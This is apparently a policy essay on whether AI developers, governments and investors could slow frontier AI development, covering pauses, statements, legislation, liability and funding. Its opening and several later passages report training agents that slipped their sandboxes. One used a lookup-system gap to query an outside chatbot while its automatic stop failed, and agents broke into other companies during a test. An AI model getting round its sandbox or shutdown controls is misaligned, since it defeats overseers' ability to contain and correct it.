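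The September incident was less serious. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris, the agent sent 18 more questions. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

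OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It resumed eleven days after the incident but abandoned the model involved, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During the red-teaming, in which the company attacked its own systems to find weaknesses, its agents found a way to get limited internet access through almost every service they tested. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI has since fixed the flaws and told the suppliers about them.

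Developers have also held back finished or nearly finished models. In April, Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos while the model was still unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says OpenAI's slower release of Astra may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly delayed a model because of hacking risks. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. After the July break-ins, the company also deactivated and encrypted a research prototype, but it had never meant to sell it.

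The American government also imposed some delays. It made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early summer and made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These cases show that a leading developer can survive losing several weeks, though not whether the companies are willing to stop.

### What stopping cost

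OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in August but didn't publish a figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June was $6.7 billion, so even the higher estimate equals about five hours of revenue. The new monitoring is likely to cost more over time, because it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The delay may hurt OpenAI more than either expense. Altman said that a new model would still come out soon but that the pause would affect later releases.

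OpenAI was already under commercial pressure when it paused frontier model training. Its quarterly revenue had grown by 18 per cent, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. These figures come from Liu (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and cover the months before the pause, so they can't show what the pause cost.

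Liu also reports that some people online suspected a marketing exercise, or thought that "safety" might become a convenient explanation for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders can't rule this out for August, because OpenAI judged for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume. It is less plausible for September, because a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to reveal that its emergency stop had failed.

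Anthropic's forced suspension is another hint of how much a few weeks matter. It took the company's best models off the market earlier that summer but plainly didn't cripple the company, which by the end of July was telling investors that its revenue had passed $65 billion a year. Anthropic might have earned more without the suspension, and it lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone, because the government was holding up OpenAI's newest model at about the same time.

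None of this shows that a developer could stop for six months without serious losses. With rivals a few months behind, a leader that stopped for that long would probably lose its lead and much of the revenue that pays for its next model. Altman and Brockman have complained that even OpenAI's short pauses put it at a real disadvantage. They may be right, but no published figures yet show this.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

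Three weeks before OpenAI announced its August pause, *Pacing the Frontier* described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The statement's only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this automation across the whole frontier, and it didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

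The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in a later count reported by Willison. A tally quoted by Zvi, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's founders. Some Meta employees also signed, but no one from xAI did.

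OpenAI endorsed the statement cautiously, saying that frontier development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios. Anthropic supported the statement outright. Google told Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, that it was committed to developing AI safely, but neither accepted nor rejected the request.

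Critics attacked the statement for opposite reasons. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it much too mild. The statement says that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", while experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is nearer 2 per cent or 90. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed this much about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also objects that "security measures" and "oversight" sound reassuring but would do little to restrain a self-improving machine. Zvi agrees with much of this, but thinks that many of the signatories would not have signed a demand to stop.

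Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubts that the request will achieve anything. It argues that the government should have stepped in before companies invested billions in the race, and that the signatories are appealing to an administration hostile to international cooperation. Yet within a week Congressman Josh Gottheimer had endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

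A more serious difficulty is that some of the signatories run the companies. Unlike a junior engineer, who has few options besides asking the government for help, Amodei and the chief scientists could have their own companies start building the tools they were asking for, such as methods for checking how much computing power a rival is using. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, says in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like the laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Competition law limits what companies can agree to, but it doesn't stop a company from researching verification.

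### What employees can do

The most successful letter by AI employees came in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. The board gave in within days. A reader of Zvi's post compares that letter with *Pacing the Frontier* and argues that staff letters work when they put pressure on management. The 2023 letter combined a credible threat with a demand the board could grant immediately. *Pacing the Frontier* made no threats or demands of the employers, which helps explain why two of them could endorse it so easily.

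The same reader thinks politicians will ignore the signatories, much as they ignored the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replies that policymakers know they lack expertise, and that a public statement from experts gives them cover to act. Both could be right, since a statement might make a law easier to pass but still not be enough to pass it.

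Speaking out also seems to carry some risk. A copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day did so anonymously. Fear for their jobs was probably one of several reasons, even at companies that supported the statement. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, and to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full reports. They now get a version with small cuts, so fewer people can check the company's reasoning against all the evidence.

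Refusing work would put more direct pressure on a company. If one engineer refuses to work on a training run, a colleague will probably do it instead. But OpenAI would find it hard to go ahead with a run if its chief scientist and chief research officer refused to start it. If the 350 OpenAI employees who signed refused together, the company would lose many people it couldn't quickly replace. Marin's argument that people need to refuse together applies well here, because these employees already know that hundreds of their colleagues share their worries.

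This power may not last. Zvi expects AI companies' employees to lose their leverage over time, and by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Once models can do most of the research, a company could carry on through a strike. The signatories worry most about this automation, and it would remove their best means of stopping it, so employees who intend to use their leverage have a reason to do so soon.

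Leaving is the least predictable option. An employee who leaves can deprive the company of scarce skills and warn the public, but might have argued for caution inside had they stayed. People who leave can also add to the race. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic left partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and they created one of its strongest competitors. An employee who leaves to slow the race should probably not join another frontier developer.

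### Unable or unwilling?

The companies' record shows that they can pause for a few weeks. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 while losing billions of dollars a quarter. Google and Meta could bear a similar delay more easily because they have large profits from advertising. Anthropic depends on AI for its income, but it was growing faster than OpenAI and has since delayed its own next model. If one of these companies doesn't pause for a few weeks after a serious warning, it either believes it doesn't need to or is unwilling to.

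Anthropic and Google have probably had the most freedom to slow down. Anthropic has strong revenue and a reputation for safety that would make a pause easier to explain to customers, while Google can fund AI from its other businesses. OpenAI has less money to spare but has used its freedom more visibly than either of them. Meta could afford to slow down, but in August, as OpenAI was announcing its pause, Zuckerberg was calling for faster American innovation, a contrast PYMNTS drew in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. xAI's absence from the July statement suggests that it is less interested in slowing down, but doesn't show how much freedom it has.

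No frontier developer has tried a pause of six months or more, and the companies may be unable to stop for that long alone. Anthropic withdrew its promise before finding out. OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks because it judged that its systems were safe enough, not because it ran out of money. OpenAI had stopped after its own models misbehaved, rather than out of concern that the field as a whole was moving too fast, although its chief executive has said that AI may need to slow down for that reason.

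Anthropic's policy contains a rule that could make it easier to check claims that a developer can't slow down. If the company decides that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and continues partly because its rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with theirs. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. A developer that says it can't afford to stop could also estimate what a pause of one, three or six months would cost, and let outside reviewers examine the figures.

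## What could governments and regulators change?

A developer that stops for six months on its own may lose its lead, but a government can make every developer in its territory stop at once. McKeown calls housing deprivation avoidable largely because the state has powers like this. It could fund housing vouchers or stop sending officers to carry out evictions. If governments have similar power over frontier AI, the race could be avoidable in her sense even if no company can end it.

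### How a binding rule changes the incentives

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains one point by cutting corners whatever its rival does, and a voluntary promise doesn't change that. Suppose a government fines developers that cut corners, and the fine multiplied by the chance of detection comes to 1.5 points. Cutting corners then brings 1.5 points instead of 3 against a careful rival, and −0.5 instead of 1 against a careless one. Being careful brings 2 and 0, so a developer does better by being careful in both cases.

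If inspectors catch only one offence in four, the fine has to be more than four times the gain to outweigh it on average. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI took in roughly $74 million a day in the three months to June, so it could treat the smaller penalty as a cost of doing business, but the larger one would be harder to ignore.

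If the race is a stag hunt, developers already prefer to be careful as long as their rivals are. A rule then works mainly by assuring each developer that the others are being careful, so reliable inspections may matter more than heavy fines.

The White House accord does little of either. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December officials and the companies added deadlines. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates will make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but each company still writes its own standards and faces no penalty for missing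 a deadline. Even the accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Laws that mostly require disclosure

The state laws passed so far mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes broadly similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028.

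None of these laws limits how fast companies develop AI. A company can satisfy SB 53 with an unambitious framework, because it chooses its own standards. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each developer would be cautious if it expected its rivals to be, the law helps a little by letting a cautious developer read its rivals' commitments. A published framework doesn't show whether a company follows it, and the Illinois audits should be more useful for checking that.

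The European Union's AI Act is stricter, and its article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Felstead mentions it as a way for governments to coordinate better safety practices across the industry. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $800 million for a company with OpenAI's revenue. The Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they train them. But it doesn't limit how fast companies train models, and it gives regulators much less power over a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

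California may soon go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for binding state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is campaigning for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody got hurt, and would have two days instead of 15 to report most incidents. The legislature has not yet passed any of these proposals.

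### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a system for frontier AI similar to US drug approval, and introduces it with the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The regulator had only 60 days to refuse. Congress extended this to 180 days and required proper clinical trials only after the thalidomide disaster.

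Requiring approval before release affects a race differently from a fine, because careless testing no longer saves time. A drug company that halves its trials doesn't reach the market sooner, since the regulator is likely to make it finish them.

*Certified Safe* proposes a process that borrows from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before starting a large training run. During training, the regulator would list requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would then check the results and set the terms of release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could evade this process by using a model only internally. This gap has become more serious since 2024, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an internal test and developers now use unreleased models to build their successors. Some dangers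 also lack reliable experiments; Anthropic's biology tests, for example, gave ambiguous results.

The United States already has a loose version of approval. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The government finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The scheme is officially voluntary, but the same administration made Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI postpone another.

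The US government has spent very little on its ability to judge frontier AI models. CAISI, its testing centre, has no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. OpenAI takes in $10 million in a little over three hours. The White House has also asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that it could alter or suppress their findings. Congress could raise the centre's budget and protect its independence without first deciding how to license models.

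### The bills before Congress

Several proposals before Congress are more ambitious, but none had become law by 5 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

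| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and independent audits | Can halt development in an emergency | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Can delay a release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability | Can cap the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
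| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutting systems down | Can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Stops development beyond a set point | Proposed |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the race itself. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take 18 months to come into force, during which several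 generations of models could appear.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before its sponsors introduced the bill. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but OpenAI's agents were unreleased and escaped from a test.

The politics of AI regulation may change in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to control what comes to a vote, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In September, Trump dismissed AI companies' calls for regulation, saying that strong rules would bankrupt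 them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Voters are less of an obstacle to regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Limits on computing power and chips

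Krueger told the Canadian Parliament that chips are the key place to intervene, because nobody could keep up the current pace without huge numbers of them and the energy to run them. Governments can limit a foreign rival's supply of chips or a domestic developer's use of computing power, but only the second limit slows developers at home.

California's plan would make companies report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and let the state cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cut in total computing power can leave a few large firms with fewer resources for safety. A cap on one use might avoid this, since a company could move the spare capacity to testing. But the capped use would be hard to define because safety research is also AI research, and Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to get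 around a loosely written cap.

For several years, the US government has required licences to sell the most advanced chips to China, but it has applied the policy unevenly. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding tighter restrictions to the annual defence bill.

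Export controls widen the American lead, which makes a domestic slowdown safer but doesn't cause one. If American developers use that lead only to get further ahead, the public is no better off. The controls may also persuade China that it has to race. Still, a government that approves 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers can't convincingly argue that fear of China prevents it from regulating its own companies.

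### Liability and the November lawsuit

Liability lets developers choose their own precautions but makes them pay for the damage when those precautions fail. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which would cover break-ins like those of the summer. Existing law may already impose some of this liability. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Wiblin, and a White House task force is considering how current liability laws apply. Its report is due in early February, 120 days after the president announced the group, under the timetable in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

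A company can't pay more than it is worth, which weakens this incentive when the possible damage is very large. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so its incentive to be careful is only a tenth of what it should be. Compulsory insurance might narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss either.

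Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to stop the race before it causes damage. They want a San Francisco court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence includes the company leaders' own warnings.

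The suit would slow developers more than any law now in force if it succeeded, but that seems a long way off. A judge would have to order a halt mainly because of harm that has not happened, then decide which training runs the order covered. It would also be bad if companies learned to keep quiet about danger because plaintiffs quote their warnings. But even an unsuccessful case might reveal internal messages about whether managers cut safety checks to keep up with competitors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, may get such messages sooner. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

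### Letting rivals cooperate

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making the sort of agreement that might end a race. Felstead lists several ways developers could cooperate on safety, including testing each other's models, reporting near misses, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The first two look fairly safe legally. An agreed pause is riskier because it resembles a cartel restricting output.

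Even a weak legal case can deter a company from working with competitors, since it may not want to spend years defending itself. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew joint guidelines which accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Felstead suggests restoring the certainty those guidelines gave companies, either through new official guidance or through a law modelled on existing protections for joint research. AI companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but few details of the arrangement are public.

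The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, but it is a one-page voluntary document and does not exempt them from antitrust law. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies using safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. He could address that concern by letting companies agree on testing and pauses, forbidding them to discuss prices or customers, and having officials attend their meetings.

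Antitrust guidance would not by itself slow any developer, but developers could no longer use the law as an excuse to refuse a rival's offer of joint testing. A statutory limit on the pace of development would avoid the antitrust problem altogether, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

### Governments that are racing too

"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord, IANS reported. A government with that attitude may treat caution as a loss, just as a company does. It can also stop other governments from using their powers. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called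 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The United States can require both OpenAI and Google to test their models, which neither company can require of the other. Most of the leading developers are American, so Washington could require audits or several weeks of testing without anyone else's agreement. It could probably also impose the waiting period Amodei proposes, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives as 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. That is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic now waits, but even 90 days is slightly less than the shortest recent estimate of China's lag, which was 93 days.

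If every generation of models had to wait that long, the delays could add up to more than the lead. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because, as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out, they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, so a government might begin with a short wait and measure the gap as it went.

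California could also act alone. Its rules can apply to companies that do business in the state, and Wiblin argues that developers couldn't move all their researchers away within months. The main obstacle is time, because a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds majority, the legislature could make it take effect immediately. If it passed by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ends. Companies might challenge the law in court as a restriction on free speech or an attempt to regulate beyond the state's borders. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed most of the plan but didn't mention the cap on automated research.

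The European Union can keep a model out of a large market, but it can't stop an American company from training it. Britain has more influence over development than the size of its market would suggest, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. No government can make a long pause safe unless both the United States and China take part.

### What an international agreement would need

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that came out of their September summit. In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though the columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that he gave no details. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what they build.

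On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain would promote it during its G20 presidency in 2027. As described so far, the compact would do more to improve disclosure than to slow AI developers down. According to Business Quarter, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain could pursue both, and a domestic law would give it a working example to show other countries.

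A real limit on speed would need verification, since each side would otherwise suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Inspectors would first have to know where the large stocks of chips are. Big data centres are hard to hide, but governments can easily lose track of smaller shipments. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was suspected of diverting chips to China, for example. Nvidia has made a start by requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

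Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. The same data centre can run existing models for customers one week and train a new one the next. An agreement would therefore need monitoring equipment or people inside the buildings, and a definition of forbidden work that both sides interpret the same way. It would also need revising, because better software lets developers do more with the same chips. Governments could try much of this at home first. California's quarterly reports on computing power, for example, would show whether outsiders can check such figures.

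### The case against intervention

Opponents of regulation can accept that AI is dangerous and still make a serious argument that delaying it also harms people. If AI would lead to a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year, postponing it by three months would result in 25,000 deaths. Those people are as real as the victims of an accident, but nobody will ever know who they were. Regulators therefore have a strong incentive to ignore them, especially since officials get blamed much more often for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one.

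Regulators may also choose the wrong rules. Developers don't yet agree on how to show that a model is safe, and officials know less than developers do. If each company uses its own method, a mistake affects only that company's models, but a mistaken legal standard binds every company. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups can't, so regulation may leave the public dependent on the few companies it was meant to restrain. A power to shut models down is also dangerous, because a government could use it against a company that had criticized it. Regulation might also allow a less scrupulous foreign government to take a permanent lead.

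The argument from lost benefits is strongest against long delays. Suppose a catastrophe would deprive the world of 50 years of AI's benefits. A three-month delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, even without counting the people the catastrophe would kill. A well-designed testing period might achieve that, but a pause in which companies waited for permission and did no safety work probably wouldn't.

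Some of the bills try to protect small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Thresholds like these address much of the complaint about start-ups, but they exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Other proposals would also restructure the industry. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to require companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and to forbid them to own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Political approval of individual companies seems much more open to abuse than a common safety standard.

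The dangers of a shutdown power are a reason to limit it by law, with a high threshold and a quick appeal to a court. They are a weak reason to keep the present arrangement, in which the administration has already held back models without a law written for the purpose. The fear of a foreign rival is a strong argument against stopping American developers for a year while China continues, but not against incident reports, audits or a few weeks of testing, since none of these would use up the American lead.

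### Whose inaction is a failure?

The American executive branch has the weakest excuse. It has held back models when it wanted to, and it controls chip exports, so it can't say it lacks the power to intervene. Its June order asked companies for time to assess frontier models, which shows it knew of some of the danger before the summer's break-ins. But it left that scheme voluntary, as it later did the accord. In February it had already helped stop Utah from going further.

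Congress has had even longer to act. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both told senators in 2023 that they supported some form of approval for frontier models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, compares the delay to Congress's failure to regulate social media. As with the judges in Dowding's example, no single member can pass a law, so it would be unfair to blame them all equally. Members who drafted workable bills have used the power they had. The leaders who decide what comes to a vote bear more responsibility, and from January most of them will be Democrats. If they pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, most of the responsibility returns to him.

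California has used its capacity to act more than any other American government, and its newest plan is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to call the state a failure. That judgment would change if the legislature let the plan lapse or passed it too late to matter. The European Union has acted within its powers, so its record now depends on whether it enforces the law. Britain has a well-funded testing institute and a leading developer on its territory but still has no AI law of its own, and waiting for an international agreement doesn't excuse that.

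China has the same duty as the United States to regulate its own developers, and it is able to do so. Neither country can yet enforce a long joint slowdown, because nobody has built the means to verify one, but both can be at fault for not trying to build them. Governments can develop and test ways of counting chips and inspecting data centres before they agree on any limit. In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support something close to this.

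## What could investors and suppliers change?

Training a frontier model takes more money and computing power than most developers could provide themselves. The companies that supply these are part of what Wartenberg would call the developers' social alignment, so in principle they could weaken the developers by withdrawing their cooperation. Many of these companies also own shares in the developers, and a few compete with them.

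### Who pays for the race

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six design, manufacture or rent out chips, so they can expect some of this money to come back to them as revenue. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price.

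Even more money flows the other way, from Anthropic to its suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses what it buys, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's reading of the company's prospectus. It will also pay SpaceX, a direct competitor through its ownership of xAI, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the computing power it has promised, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the year to September.

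OpenAI still depends on private investors. One of the biggest is Japan's SoftBank, whose investment was due to reach about $65 billion by October, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta need outside investors much less. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $132.2 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Meta can draw on its advertising revenue. xAI gets its money through SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June.

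Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Nvidia sells many of the chips and, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, has invested in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies, so it profits from the race whichever company is ahead.

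### Why the spending makes delay expensive

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing fast. Its revenue rose by 47 per cent in that quarter, but Zvi calls this disappointing. He thinks one reason was that its models had become less attractive than OpenAI's, and he expects a better model to restore growth. If he is right, delaying a release makes it harder for Anthropic to meet these commitments.

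OpenAI has less room for delay. It lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wanted to postpone the company's listing because it had missed growth targets and had $600 billion of infrastructure commitments. Altman refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion, although the number of ChatGPT users had stalled at around 900 million. A company in that position needs something to show investors, most obviously a new model.

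The pressure also comes from investors' own finances. SoftBank's shares fell 13 per cent in a day on reports that OpenAI's listing might be delayed. Employees now have more to lose too. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, and most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days. An engineer who might have argued for a long pause in October could lose a lot of money if the company agreed to one in December.

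But money can also make a pause affordable. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and share sales have since brought in roughly another $105 billion. Only $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. It could pay those more than three times over, so it could hardly cite a lack of money as a reason not to pause for three months. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus is less firm. Zvi reads it as ruling out pacing the frontier alone, and as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

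### Conditions on money and computing power

SoftBank showed in 2025 that an investor can change how a developer is organized. It agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could shrink to $20 billion if the nonprofit-controlled company didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October. The condition made the company more attractive to investors but had no obvious safety benefit.

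An investor could use the same method to ask for an independent audit. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and some of it depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A company that can set milestones in a contract can also require a safety test. Anthropic could probably have refused such a condition from the six suppliers that invested in November, since their $26 billion was only about a ninth of the money it had available, but their chips and data centres would be much harder to replace.

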